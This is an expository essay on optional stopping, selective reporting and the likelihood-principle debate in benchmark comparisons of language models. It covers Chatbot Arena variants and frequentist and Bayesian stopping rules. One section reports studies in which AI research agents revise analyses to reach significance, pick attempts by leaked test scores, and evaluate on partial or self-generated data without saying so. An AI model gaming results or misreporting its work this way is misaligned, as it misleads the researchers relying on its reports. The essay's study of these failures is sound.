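*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented selection on Chatbot Arena, which scores models using visitors' votes. Companies could test several private variants of a model, publish the score of the one they preferred and withhold the rest. By sampling the site's comparisons between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including the site's leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10. The researchers couldn't see the private scores, so they don't know how much any company gained or whether a good score ended its testing.

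LMArena, which runs the site, disputes much of this. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it says that its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any company may submit as many variants as the site has capacity for. Both sides have an interest, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which has models on it.

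They also disagree about the size of the advantage. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, the best score rose by about 100 points with 10 variants according to one passage of the paper, and by about 50 points with 20 variants according to another. LMArena replied that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. In its own simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a note setting out the site's technical objections, adds that the original simulation mixed real differences between variants with luck in the votes. Only the gain from luck is a problem, because finding a better variant is a legitimate use of a benchmark.

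If 27 variants are identical, luck alone will put the best score about two standard errors above their true score on average. With a 95% interval of plus or minus 20 points, the standard error is about 10, so the gain from luck is about 20 points. This gain shrinks as votes accumulate, which makes LMArena's figure for 3,000 votes plausible. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require real differences between the variants.

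Even so, small gains can change a ranking. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap, so the scores are consistent with equal quality. But a company that could publish only the higher score would still have gained four places by luck.

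LMArena argues that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, LMArena planned to label its model's score provisional until the model had 2,000 votes from after release. A score based only on those votes would have none of the lucky excess, but a score that pools them with 2,000 votes from before release would keep half of it.

### How often researchers do this

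Counts of how researchers use p-values don't measure how often results decide the sample size. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues examined the 439 papers at ACL 2018, a leading conference on natural language processing. They found p-values in 73, confidence intervals in 6 and Bayesian methods in none, although almost all used the word "significant" or a variant of it. These figures are from before large language models dominated the field.

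Their survey went to about 450 researchers, of whom 55 replied, so the respondents may not be typical. About 82% expected a claim that one system "significantly improves" on another to rest on a hypothesis test, and 57% expected the improvement to be notable. The survey covered how people read claims of significance, not whether they had added seeds or items after a disappointing result.

Neither Sadeqi Azer and colleagues nor Khosravi and Huo measured how often machine-learning researchers extend a comparison after a result narrowly misses significance. The 58% of researchers who admitted to collecting more data after checking for significance were psychologists, whose experiments differ too much from benchmark evaluations for the figure to apply to them. Published papers are little help because they usually give only the final number of seeds or items.

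### AI agents that run experiments

AI agents can now decide after each experiment whether to run another. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that optional stopping is a risk here too, but gives no measurements.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured a related problem in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*. They gave eleven language models data from randomized experiments in which the treatment had no effect. Each model had ten rounds to revise how it adjusted for differences between participants, and saw the estimated effect and its confidence interval each time. When asked whether the effect was significant, the models reported a 95% interval that excluded zero in 11.1% of experiments. The intervals from their first analyses, chosen before they saw any results, excluded zero in 7.5%. Revising the analysis after seeing results therefore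 accounts for about 3.6 points of the excess over 5%, and the other 2.5 points were already present in the first analyses.

He et al. also cite Asher et al., who found that reframing a request can be enough to get language models to hunt for significant results when they otherwise tend not to.

Luo and colleagues found selection on test scores in two systems that carry out machine-learning research, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory. Both score their own attempts to decide which to pursue or report, and the test-set results are available during scoring. Luo and colleagues took sets of five attempts, ranked by their results on the training and validation data, and reversed the test scores so that the worst attempt appeared to have the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 then picked the worst attempt in 49% of 200 trials, compared with none when the test scores were unchanged. For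 Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. These systems ran on older models, so current agents may behave differently.

In both studies, the agents chose among results or analyses but did not control the amount of data. The studies therefore don't show how often an agent would stop at a favourable result if it controlled the sample size. Luo and colleagues did notice that both systems sometimes evaluated their methods on only part of the data they had been given, or on data they had generated themselves, without saying so in the paper. In one such case, the reason recorded in the logs was to make the experiments faster.

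Such choices are easier to detect when an agent's logs record them than when a human researcher doesn't write them down. Luo and colleagues had a language model judge whether research projects had selectively reported favourable results, as half of them had. Its accuracy was 53.5%, little better than guessing, when it saw only the finished paper, and 70% when it also saw the logs and code.

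## Should the experimenter's intention matter?

A log records what a team did, but a p-value also depends on what the team would have done if the results had been different. Suppose a team trains two methods with the same number of seeds each, gets a two-sided p-value of 0.04 and publishes the result. A reviewer asks what the team would have done if the p-value had been 0.06. The team admits that it would have doubled the number of seeds for each method and tested them all together.

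The team never trained those extra seeds, but having the option to train them changes the calculation. The table assumes that the team knows how much its results vary between seeds.

| What the team would have done if the first result had not been significant | p-value for the result it got | False-positive rate of the whole procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Reported it | 0.040 | 5.0% |
| Added seeds if p was between 0.05 and 0.20 | 0.054 | 6.8% |
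| Added seeds in every case | 0.065 | 8.3% |

Each p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a final z at least as far from zero as the observed 2.05, whether it comes after one batch of seeds or two. The team's result is significant only in the first row. Statisticians have argued since the 1940s about whether the same seeds and scores should count as weaker evidence in the other two rows.

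### The likelihood principle

The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data, read as a function of the unknown parameter. According to the *likelihood principle*, this function holds all the evidence that an experiment provides about the parameter, and two functions that differ only by a constant factor hold the same evidence. Let θ be the probability that model A wins a discordant item. For a score of 9–3, the likelihoods under the two plans are

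- stop after 12 disagreements: 220 θ<sup>9</sup>(1 − θ)<sup>3</sup>
- stop at B's third win: 55 θ<sup>9</sup>(1 − θ)<sup>3</sup>

The constants cancel in the ratio of the likelihoods at two values of θ. Under both plans, the data are 4.8 times as probable if A wins 75% of discordant items as they are if A wins 50%. Anyone who accepts the likelihood principle must therefore treat the evidence as identical, even though the p-values are 0.073 and 0.033. This implies the *stopping rule principle*, under which the reason for ending data collection makes no difference to the evidence.

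The likelihood principle applies only after the data are in, so it doesn't make all designs equally good. *The Likelihood Principle* (Berger and Wolpert, 1988) compares two experiments that each have three possible outcomes. A simple test of one hypothesis against another has error rates of 10% and 9% in the first experiment, and 74% and 2.6% in the second. Yet each outcome has the same likelihood ratio in both experiments. For the first outcome, for example, the ratio is 10 to 1 in both. Someone who accepts the principle would prefer to run the first experiment, but would draw the same conclusion from the same outcome of either.

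### Birnbaum's theorem

In 1962, the statistician Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two ideas that many of its opponents accept. The first is *conditionality*, the idea that if a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, only the one that was run matters. Suppose a coin toss decides whether to compare two models on a benchmark of 100 items or one of 10,000 items, and the larger benchmark is chosen. Few people would widen the confidence interval to allow for the smaller one.

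The second idea is *sufficiency*. A summary of the data is sufficient if, once the summary is known, the probabilities of the remaining details don't depend on the parameter. Two results with the same sufficient summary then provide the same evidence about the parameter.

The proof is short when applied to the 9–3 score. Suppose a coin toss chooses between the two plans.

1. By conditionality, a 9–3 score from the chosen plan carries the same evidence as it would if the team had adopted that plan without a coin toss.
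2. Suppose someone learns that the score was 9–3 but not which plan produced it. The probability that the team stopped after 12 disagreements is 220/(220 + 55), or 80%, whatever the value of θ. Learning the plan therefore reveals nothing about θ, and by sufficiency the 9–3 score carries the same evidence under both plans.
3. Together, these steps make the evidence from the two original experiments equal.

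The same argument works for any two results with proportional likelihoods. Berger and Wolpert conclude that anyone who rejects the likelihood principle must also reject conditionality or sufficiency, and they think nothing in statistics is as obvious as conditionality.

Birnbaum later rejected the likelihood principle, as the philosopher Deborah Mayo describes in *"Intentions" is the new code word for "error probabilities"*, a post on her blog Error Statistics. By 1968, he accepted the principle only when the parameter had two possible values, named in advance. Otherwise, he thought, it allowed interpretations that could be "seriously misleading with high probability". He wanted a method to rarely find strong evidence for a false hypothesis over a true one, and to find strong evidence for the true one much more often. Whether a method does this depends on the stopping rule, so his requirement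 conflicts with the principle he had derived.

Mayo argued in *Statistical Science* in 2014 that the proof fails, because someone can accept both conditionality and sufficiency and still reject the likelihood principle. In the 9–3 example, if the team ignores which plan the coin chose, as the second step allows, the p-value is the average over both plans, 0.053. But under conditionality, the team must use the plan it followed, which gives 0.073 or 0.033. The two steps of the proof rely on different sampling distributions, so no single p-value fits both.

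One of the discussants, A. P. Dawid, objected that Mayo's version of conditionality was not Birnbaum's. Birnbaum had stated it as an equation between two amounts of evidence, and such equations can be chained together no matter how the evidence is calculated. Mayo treats it as an instruction about which sampling distribution to use. People who use p-values can follow the instruction without accepting the equation, so Birnbaum's theorem doesn't force them to give up p-values. But they still have to explain why the experimenter's plan should change the evidence when it doesn't change the likelihood.

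### The case for ignoring the stopping rule

Statisticians debated this question at a 1959 meeting, published as *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage and others, 1962). Leonard Savage recalled George Barnard arguing to him in 1952 that the stopping rule should not affect how the data are interpreted, because an experiment's design is what the experimenter intended, and that intention is "locked up inside his head". Savage had thought it a scandal that anyone in the profession could propose something so wrong. By 1959 he could hardly believe that anyone resisted the idea, though he had never been comfortable with Barnard's argument for it.

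Edwards, Lindman and Savage stressed in 1963 that treating stopping rules as irrelevant to the evidence has practical benefits, since researchers can then collect data until they have proved their point, disproved it, or run out of time, money or patience. Berger and Wolpert give an example of what can happen when stopping rules do count. A scientist brings a statistician 100 observations with a z of 2.0 and says they would have collected another 100 if the result hadn't been significant. A procedure with two looks needs a cut-off of 2.18, so the result isn't significant and the scientist has to collect the other 100.

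If z is 2.1 after 200 observations, the result is still not significant, although it would have been if the scientist had not also calculated z halfway through. If z is 2.2, the statistician asks what the scientist would have done next. The scientist would have collected 100 more observations if a grant had been renewed, so the significance of the existing data depends on the funder's decision.

Berger and Wolpert imagine an experimenter who dies without recording the stopping rule, so a frequentist has to guess it. Lindsey (1997), in *Stopping rules and the likelihood function*, replies that the experimenter may not have recorded a prior distribution either, and asks whether a Bayesian could then proceed. This only partly answers the objection, because a Bayesian can use someone else's prior, whereas the stopping rule is a fact about the experiment.

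In the other story, by John Pratt, an engineer measures the voltages of some electron tubes, and all of them fall between 75 and 99. A statistician then learns that the meter stops at 100 volts and says that the analysis must allow for readings it would have cut off. The engineer has a second meter with a higher range and would have used it if necessary, so the statistician accepts the original analysis. But the second meter turns out to have been broken that day, and the statistician asks for a new analysis.

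Benchmarks raise a similar problem. Suppose an evaluation stops any task after an hour, and every task finishes within 50 minutes. A strict frequentist analysis of running times has to allow for the limit even though no task reached it. The correction would usually be tiny, because a limit that affected many tasks would probably have stopped some in the sample.

### Can a determined experimenter mislead?

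At the 1959 meeting, Peter Armitage objected that someone could deliberately stop when the data had moved far enough from a hypothesis. "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that," he said. Savage answered with the example of an urn that holds either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. The same calculation applies to two models, A and B, if one of them wins three quarters of discordant items and nobody knows which. Each win for A multiplies the likelihood ratio in its favour by 3, and each win for B divides it by 3.

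Suppose a supporter of A keeps adding items until the ratio exceeds 10. For this to happen, A must get three wins ahead, which gives a ratio of 27. If B is really the better model, the probability that A ever gets three wins ahead is (1/3)<sup>3</sup>, or 1 in 27, however many items are added. Savage's general result is that a ratio of 10 or more in favour of a false hypothesis has a probability of at most 1 in 10.

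The guarantee is weaker when the parameter can take any value. An experimenter can keep sampling until a 95% interval excludes zero, and someone who ignores the stopping rule will then conclude that the effect is not zero. Berger and Wolpert concede that the experimenter has done this honestly, but argue that it is a problem only if the effect could plausibly have been exactly zero, in which case the analysis should have given zero some prior probability from the start.

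Barnard changed his mind for a related reason. He still considered the stopping rule irrelevant when choosing between fully specified hypotheses, but he thought it mattered when checking whether the data agree with a single hypothesis without a definite alternative. His example was a researcher who tests for extrasensory perception until the result is significant at one in ten thousand. Barnard would ask how long this took, because a long wait makes the result very weak evidence.

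On a benchmark, the likelihood also reflects how long the experimenter waited, because a z of 3.09 after a million items means the observed gap is tiny. Someone estimating the gap will not be badly misled, but someone who keeps testing and adopts A once z passes 3.09 will eventually adopt it even if it is no better than B.

### The error-statistical reply

Mayo's *Who is allowed to cheat?* (2013), also on the Error Statistics blog, gives the fullest defence of taking stopping rules into account. Under her approach, which she calls *error statistics*, a result supports a claim only if the procedure would probably have given a different result had the claim been false. Collecting data until the result is significant makes a false claim more likely to pass, so it is a weaker test of the claim.

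In Mayo's view, the word "intention" hides the stopping rule's effect on the experiment. An experimenter's intentions also determine which subjects to study and which instruments to use, but nobody calls it subjective to account for the instrument. A team that extends its experiments after disappointing results does something physically different from a team that doesn't, because it trains more models, and it reports more differences that don't exist.

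Mayo's colleague I. J. Good liked to say that a user of significance tests can cheat by pretending to have a plane to catch, like a gambler who leaves the table when ahead. Mayo replied that error statisticians require the false-positive rate of the whole procedure, so hiding the other looks at the data would break their rules. When she suggested that Bayesians might be the ones allowed to cheat, since they are free to ignore those looks, Good said he had never thought of it that way.

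Mayo also rejects Berger and Wolpert's story about the grant. In a later post on Error Statistics, she considers a researcher who planned 100 observations, collected them and got a p-value of 0.02. Mayo says the p-value is the same even if a disappointing result might have tempted the researcher to continue. Otherwise no p-value could be trusted, because almost anyone might have misbehaved in other circumstances. An admission of temptation is a reason to check the researcher's future work more carefully.

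Mayo describes a different researcher than Berger and Wolpert do. Berger and Wolpert's scientist agrees that the procedure was implicitly two-stage, whereas Mayo's had a fixed plan and at most a temptation to break it. The team that would have added seeds at 0.06 could be like either one. If it had planned one batch and merely felt that it might have continued, Mayo would accept the p-value of 0.04. If adding seeds was part of its procedure, she would want the procedure's error rate, which is 6.8% or 8.3% in the table.

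Even then, the p-value doesn't have to change. The table ranks results by z, regardless of when the team stopped. Another convention ranks every result that was significant after the first batch above every result from a second batch. Under that convention the p-value is 0.04 in all three rows, because the first batch gives a z of 2.05 or more in either direction 4% of the time. The false-positive rates stay the same, because they depend on when the team declares a difference, not on how the results are ranked.

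### Separating evidence from error rates

Lew accepts parts of both positions. He argues that an unadjusted p-value and its sample size identify a likelihood function, and that this function, and therefore the evidence, is the same whatever the stopping rule. Error rates, in his view, are properties of the design and the experimenter's behaviour, so correcting the p-value for the stopping rule confuses evidence with error rates.

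Lew tested this by simulating experiments that compared two groups of 5 observations and added 5 more to each group if the p-value was between 0.05 and 0.15. As expected, when there was no effect, the p-values no longer had their usual distribution. He then selected the experiments that had grown to 10 per group and ended with a one-sided p-value of 0.005. The true effects in those experiments followed the distribution that the likelihood function predicts for a fixed sample of 10 per group. The extra look changed how often small p-values occurred, but not what a given p-value and sample size implied about the effect.

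Under Lew's view, the team has a p-value of 0.04, reported with the number of seeds, and a separate error rate for its procedure. The two are compatible. In 1,000 comparisons of equally good methods, a team that never adds seeds gets 50 false positives. A team that adds seeds after every non-significant result gets the same 50 after its first batch and about 33 more after its second, all from comparisons with twice as many seeds.

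A reader who knows that a result came from the first batch therefore has no reason to trust it less because of what the team would have done next. But a reader who sees only the word "significant" can't tell whether the result came from the first batch, and needs to know the procedure's 8.3% false-positive rate. Lew's approach works only if the reader knows the sample size and treats the p-value as a guide to the likelihood. If the reader uses 0.05 as a threshold for action, the procedure's error rate is what matters.

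In *Stopping rules and Bayesian analysis*, the Bayesian statistician Andrew Gelman argues instead that researchers can ignore the stopping rule when estimating an effect, provided their model allows for change over time. Suppose model A leads model B by two points for the first half of an evaluation, then a provider updates one of the models and the lead disappears. A team that runs the whole evaluation estimates an average lead of one point, while a team that stops before the update because A is ahead estimates two. An analysis that assumes a constant gap is wrong in both cases, but stopping early because A is ahead biases the estimate in A's favor.

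Gelman thinks the stopping rule always matters for *model checking*, which means comparing the observed data with data the model would produce if someone repeated the study. A p-value is one such comparison, and the repetitions have to follow the same stopping rule as the original. The team that would have added seeds can therefore ignore the rule when it estimates the gap, as long as its software and hardware would have been the same for both batches. If it also reports a p-value, the calculation should account for the possibility of the second batch.

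Lindsey gives another reason to keep the full record. To stop at a chosen number of heads, an experimenter has to watch every flip and so learns their order. If a head comes up on exactly every fifth flip, the flips are clearly not independent, but the totals don't show it. Similarly, if all of model A's wins over model B come from one subject, the win totals don't show that. The likelihood based on the totals is sufficient only if its assumptions hold.

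### When the decision to stop is evidence

Even Berger and Wolpert make an exception for *informative* stopping rules, which carry information about the parameter beyond what is in the data. The exception is narrow. If a team stops at B's third win, the number of disagreements tends to be larger when A is stronger, but a score of 9–3 already includes that number, so the rule adds no further information.

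In an example from Berger and Wolpert, a success rate is either 0.49 or 0.51. Observations arrive about once a second if the rate is 0.49 and about once an hour if it is 0.51. The experiment ends with the first observation after one minute, so it will produce about 60 observations if the success rate is 0.49 and almost always just one if it is 0.51. The number of observations is nearly enough to identify the success rate, and the successes and failures add very little. Berger and Wolpert account for this by treating the arrival times as data.

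The stopping rule in a benchmark comparison could be informative in a similar way. Suppose a manager ends a public evaluation once the models' scores on an unpublished benchmark favour A. The decision to stop is then evidence about A that the public results don't contain. Adding the unpublished scores to the analysis removes the problem. Berger and Wolpert expect truly informative stopping rules to be rare once researchers include everything they observed.

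Lindsey describes a rule that looks similar but conceals data. An experimenter reports three trials, with one success and two failures. The rule was to report only the first three trials if the fourth failed, and all four if it succeeded. If θ is the success rate, the likelihood from the reported trials is θ(1 − θ)<sup>2</sup>, which is highest at one third. But anyone who knows the rule can infer that the fourth trial failed, which makes the likelihood θ(1 − θ)<sup>3</sup>, highest at one quarter.

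A team that trains a fourth seed and leaves it out when the result is disappointing is reporting its results selectively. The likelihood principle doesn't justify this, because it applies to all the observed data. No theory of evidence justifies leaving out a trained seed, including those that allow the team to ignore its stopping rule.

### A private thought and a documented plan

Barnard's original argument depends on the stopping plan being hidden, which it sometimes is. The team may not know exactly what it would have done if the p-value had been 0.06, and if a reviewer asks weeks later, its answer is a guess. The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach imagine two scientists who run a trial together, each with a different private stopping rule, and both rules happen to be met at the same moment.

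Suppose two experimenters are comparing models A and B. One wants to stop after 12 disagreements and the other at B's third win, and they stop with A ahead 9–3, which satisfies both. If they would have stopped as soon as either was satisfied, the p-value is 0.033. If they would have continued until both were, it is 0.073. They may never have discussed which they would do, and it seems odd that the evidence should depend on it. The practical response is to report both p-values, since neither is clearly right.

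A written stopping rule can be tested without knowing the experimenter's intention. If an evaluation script trains more seeds whenever the p-value is between 0.05 and 0.20, anyone can run it many times on equally good methods to measure its false-positive rate. The same is true of an automated research agent with a fixed rule for repeating experiments.

A team's habits fall between a written stopping rule and a private intention. Even if the team never wrote down a rule, its earlier experiments can show whether it usually adds seeds after a near miss. If it did so in 15 of its last 20 near misses, its procedure has a false-positive rate above 5%, whatever it says about its intentions. If it has always trained the same number of seeds and stopped, no past behavior supports an admission that it might have continued this time.

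The correction a team can make also depends on its records. If the stopping rule was written in a script, the team can calculate the error rate exactly. If the rule was a habit, the team can only estimate the rate. If the team only thought about running more seeds, it can report the p-value of 0.04 and the number of seeds, say that it had no fixed rule, and give the 0.054 and 0.065 from the table to show how much the answer depends on what it would have done. That range covers only one extra batch, and a team that might have continued indefinitely could not put a limit on the range.

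## Do Bayesian methods remove the problem?

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior distribution*, which describes how plausible each value of the unknown quantity was before anyone saw the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result to add up to one, which gives the *posterior distribution*.

For the 9–3 score, let θ be the probability that model A wins a discordant item and π(θ) its prior. The likelihood is cθ<sup>9</sup>(1 − θ)<sup>3</sup>, where only the constant c depends on the stopping plan. The posterior is

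cθ<sup>9</sup>(1 − θ)<sup>3</sup>π(θ) / ∫cθ<sup>9</sup>(1 − θ)<sup>3</sup>π(θ)dθ = θ<sup>9</sup>(1 − θ)<sup>3</sup>π(θ) / ∫θ<sup>9</sup>(1 − θ)<sup>3</sup>π(θ)dθ

The constant c cancels, as the likelihood principle requires. With a uniform prior, the probability that A is better (θ above 0.5) is 95.4% under both plans, although the p-values are 0.073 and 0.033. The constant also cancels for any stopping rule based only on the results so far, provided the prior is the same under each plan.

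Benavoli et al. and Sadeqi Azer et al. both count it as an advantage of Bayesian methods that the same data give the same posterior whatever the stopping rule. The stopping rule still affects how often a team ends up with a misleading posterior.

### A region of practical equivalence

A posterior gives a probability for any claim about the gap between two models, including that the gap is too small to matter. Benavoli and colleagues treat two classifiers as practically equivalent if their true accuracies differ by less than one percentage point, and call the range from −1 to +1 points the *region of practical equivalence*. They calculate the probability that the gap lies below, inside or above this region, and make a decision if one of these probabilities exceeds 95%. This rule minimises the expected loss if a wrong decision is 20 times as bad as no decision.

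On the anneal dataset, AODE led naive Bayes by 1.94 points, with a p-value of 0.0007. The posterior probability that its true lead exceeds one point is 95.4%, which is only just high enough for a decision despite the very small p-value.

Benavoli and colleagues compared five classifiers in all ten pairings on their 54 datasets, which makes 540 comparisons.

| Result of the corrected t-test | Comparisons | Practically different | Practically equivalent | No decision |
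|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 199 | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant | 341 | 0 | 74 | 267 |

The region is most useful where the t-test found no significant difference, because a t-test can't show that two classifiers are equivalent. However, 40 of the 74 equivalences came from one pair, a decision-tree algorithm and a slightly modified version of it. For the other nine pairs, the analysis found equivalence in only 34 of 291 non-significant comparisons.

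The stricter treatment of the significant results comes from the region, not from Bayes' rule. Benavoli and colleagues used a flat prior, which favours no value of the gap over any other. Under this prior, the probability that the lead exceeds one point is at least 95% exactly when a one-sided t-test at the 5% level rejects a lead of one point or less. A frequentist test against a one-point margin would therefore have confirmed the same 142 differences.

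Researchers use the same approach for language models. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) compares methods for detecting and changing features inside these models, using a region of 0.01 on each metric and a 95% threshold. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Bayesian intervals for the difference between two models on small benchmarks, where the usual normal approximation is unreliable.

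### The Bayes factor on ARC-easy

Sadeqi Azer and colleagues compared BERT with Reading Strategies using both a region of practical equivalence and a Bayes factor. They gave each system's accuracy a uniform prior from 0 to 100%. The posterior probability that BERT is better is 99.6%, which is one minus the one-sided p-value of 0.0037. The 95% posterior interval for BERT's lead runs from 0.94 to 6.12 points.

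The lower end of the 95% interval is just inside the region of plus or minus one point. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues conclude that the experiment can't support a claim that BERT leads by at least one point with 95% probability. But they calculate that only 2.7% of the posterior is inside the region, so the probability of such a lead is about 97%. Requiring the whole interval to lie outside the region is stricter than requiring 95% probability, because roughly 2.5% of the posterior is below the interval's lower end. Under the rule of Benavoli and colleagues, BERT would be practically better.

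The Bayes factor is 1.38 in favour of a gap of less than one point, but the posterior odds are 36 to 1 against a gap that small. These results are consistent because a Bayes factor measures how far the data changed the odds. The odds against were already about 50 to 1 under the uniform prior, because it gives an 81% probability to gaps of more than 10 points.

The table shows how the results change with the prior. The last two rows use a normal distribution centred on zero for the gap.

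| Prior | Probability that BERT leads by more than one point, before the data | After the data | Bayes factor for a gap within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform accuracies | 49% | 97% | 1.38 |
| Gap with a standard deviation of 5 points | 42% | 96% | 0.19 |
| Gap with a standard deviation of 1 point | 16% | 64% | 0.26 |

Replacing the uniform prior with one that has a standard deviation of 5 points barely changes the posterior, but the Bayes factor now favours a larger gap by about 5 to 1. The narrowest prior changes the posterior as well, since someone who expects gaps of about one point will attribute much of a 3.5-point lead to luck. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues suggest reporting the Bayes factor under several reasonable priors, or using posterior intervals if no prior is easy to defend.

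Neither method corrects a wrong model of the data. These calculations treat the two systems as if they had answered different questions, as the original p-value did.

### Peeking at a posterior

Evaluation software can recalculate a posterior any number of times. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes a method that updates the posterior after every answer, then tests the prompt whose outcome is least certain. Such frequent updates make it tempting to stop as soon as the posterior looks decisive.

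With a flat prior and normally distributed data, the posterior probability that an effect is positive equals one minus the one-sided p-value, as Massonnaud, Manns and colleagues (2026) show in *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics*. A team that stops when the posterior probability that either model is better passes 97.5% therefore stops at the same time as a team that stops when the two-sided p-value falls below 0.05. If the models are equally accurate, both teams wrongly declare a winner 14.2% of the time with five looks at the data and 37.4% of the time with 100.

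A very wide prior does little to stop repeated looks at the data from raising the false-positive rate. In *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs*, Zhou and Ji (2021) gave the effect a normal prior with the same spread as single observations. They stopped when the posterior probability of a positive effect passed 95%, with at most 1,000 observations. When the true effect was zero, the false-positive rate was 5% with one look, 13% with five, 17% with ten and 39% with 1,000.

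A narrower prior offers more protection. With five looks, Zhou and Ji brought the false-positive rate down to 5% by shrinking the prior's standard deviation to 0.054 times that of one observation. For two models that disagree on 10% of items, that standard deviation is about 1.7 points, which is plausible for closely matched models. The narrower prior acts like a stricter threshold at early looks, requiring a z of 2.71 after 200 items but only 1.91 after 1,000. But the width that gives 5% depends on the number of looks, so a team that chooses its prior this way still has to plan its looks in advance.

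The region of practical equivalence also helps. Suppose two equally accurate models disagree on 10% of items. A team checks the results after every 1,000 items and stops when the flat-prior probability that either model leads by more than one percentage point passes 95%. The team will wrongly announce a lead that large at most 1.2% of the time, however many times it checks, because gaps due to chance shrink as items accumulate while the one-point margin stays the same.

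This protection disappears at the edge of the region. If A's true lead is exactly one point, the team will falsely claim a larger lead about 13% of the time with five looks and 17% with ten. If the team keeps looking indefinitely, it is certain to make that false claim eventually. That may be acceptable, since mistaking a one-point lead for a slightly larger one seldom does much harm.

### The debate among psychologists

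Sanborn and Hills (2013) accepted that the stopping rule doesn't change a Bayes factor, but asked how often an experimenter could get the Bayes factor they wanted by choosing when to stop. They found two situations in which this was easy.

In one case, neither hypothesis is true. Take again the hypotheses that A wins three quarters of discordant items and that B does, and suppose that the models are in fact equally good. The logarithm of the Bayes factor is then a random walk that eventually reaches any level. A supporter of either model needs a lead of three wins to pass 10 to 1, and has a 76% chance of getting it within 100 discordant items. In Sanborn and Hills's simulations of such a case, more than half of the experimenters who could stop anywhere between 20 and 200 observations reached 100 to 1 for whichever hypothesis they preferred.

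The other situation arises when two models differ slightly and a Bayes factor compares exact equality with a wide alternative hypothesis. As in Lindley's paradox, moderate amounts of data then favour equality, and only a larger sample reverses this. Someone who wants to show that the models are equal can stop collecting data before the reversal.

Suppose A's true lead is one point and 10% of items are discordant. With the unit-information prior, which allows gaps of around 32 points, a single look at 1,000 items gives a Bayes factor of at least 10 for exact equality 69% of the time. Adding earlier looks can only raise the chance that at least one of them reaches 10. With a prior standard deviation of one point, the Bayes factor for equality can't exceed 1.4 at 1,000 items. Sanborn and Hills therefore recommend that reviewers ask for the calculation under a range of priors.

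Sanborn and Hills also found that false evidence against exact equality remained rare in their simulations, even with optional stopping. Stopping on a p-value does not limit false positives in this way.

The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder replied in 2014 that Sanborn and Hills had judged Bayesian statistics by a frequentist standard. He asked whether posterior odds are still *calibrated*, meaning that among all experiments that end with odds of 3.5 to 1, the favoured hypothesis is true 3.5 times as often as the other.

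Rouder tested whether optional stopping distorts Bayesian odds by simulating equal numbers of experiments with no effect and with effects drawn from the prior. Each experiment stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis, or after 25 observations. Among experiments with the same computed odds, the ratio of those with an effect to those without matched the odds, as it did with a fixed sample size.

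A Bayes factor of 10 means that the results are ten times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. The stopping rule determines which sets of results become final in the same way under both hypotheses, so it does not change this ratio. If half of a laboratory's modifications do nothing and the gains from the others follow its prior, at most one in eleven of the improvements it announces when the Bayes factor reaches 10 will be false, however often it checks the results.

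Rouder's result is compatible with Sanborn and Hills's. Sanborn and Hills fixed the true effect and counted how often the evidence favored the wrong hypothesis. Rouder drew true effects from the prior, grouped the results that had the same odds, and checked whether those odds matched how often each hypothesis was true.

De Heide and Grünwald (2018) argue in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* that this average is the weak point. Most researchers use default priors, which statisticians chose for mathematical convenience and few people would defend as descriptions of real effects. A common default for the t-test assigns a probability of more than 5% to a positive effect of at least six standard deviations.

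De Heide and Grünwald repeated the simulation with this prior but set every nonzero true effect to 0.3 standard deviations. The posterior odds were only slightly off when the sample size was fixed, but with optional stopping they were considerably too high in experiments that stopped early.

The uniform prior for ARC-easy has the same weakness. It assigns an 81% chance to two models differing by more than 10 points, which nobody expects when comparing successive versions of a model. Calibration averaged over such gaps is therefore not very reassuring.

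Some default priors depend on the stopping plan, so the same 9–3 score can give different posterior probabilities. Jeffreys' prior, a standard default, is one example because its formula takes the experiment's design into account. It gives a 96.1% probability that A is better if the team planned 12 disagreements, and 97.5% if the team planned to stop at B's third win. The default Bayes factors for tables of counts, which could compare the right and wrong answers of two models on separate sets of questions, also use different priors for different plans. They fail all three of de Heide and Grünwald's criteria for handling optional stopping.

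De Heide and Grünwald propose testing whether someone really believes a prior by asking whether they would bet on it. Jeffreys' prior for a coin makes it a good bet to win 11 cents if the coin almost always lands the same way and lose a dollar if it is almost fair. Most of the Bayesians they asked declined this bet, though all were willing to use the prior for testing. De Heide and Grünwald accept optional stopping for people who believe their priors, but think everyone else should be as careful about it as a frequentist.

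### Stopping on precision

Kruschke recommends stopping when the estimate is precise enough, regardless of its value. The team chooses a width for its 95% posterior interval and collects data until the interval is that narrow. It compares the interval with the region of practical equivalence only after data collection ends.

Suppose the region is plus or minus one point and the target width is 1.6 points. If 10% of items are discordant, the team needs about 6,000 items. Because precision hardly depends on which model is ahead, a lucky streak for A can't end the evaluation early, and the estimated gap is nearly unbiased. Stopping when the interval leaves the region, or when a Bayes factor passes a threshold, selects extreme samples and exaggerates the gap.

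The main limitation is that the rule requires 6,000 items even when fewer would be enough. If A is really five points ahead, 1,000 items would usually make that clear. Many benchmarks don't have 6,000 items.

The result may also be inconclusive. With an interval 1.6 points wide, the team can declare two models equivalent only if the observed gap is below 0.2 points. That happens for about 38% of pairs that are exactly equal. Raising this to 80% takes about 10,500 items. If the true gap is exactly one point, the interval will contain the edge of the region 95% of the time at any sample size. Kruschke accepts inconclusive results because the aim is to measure the gap, not to force a decision.

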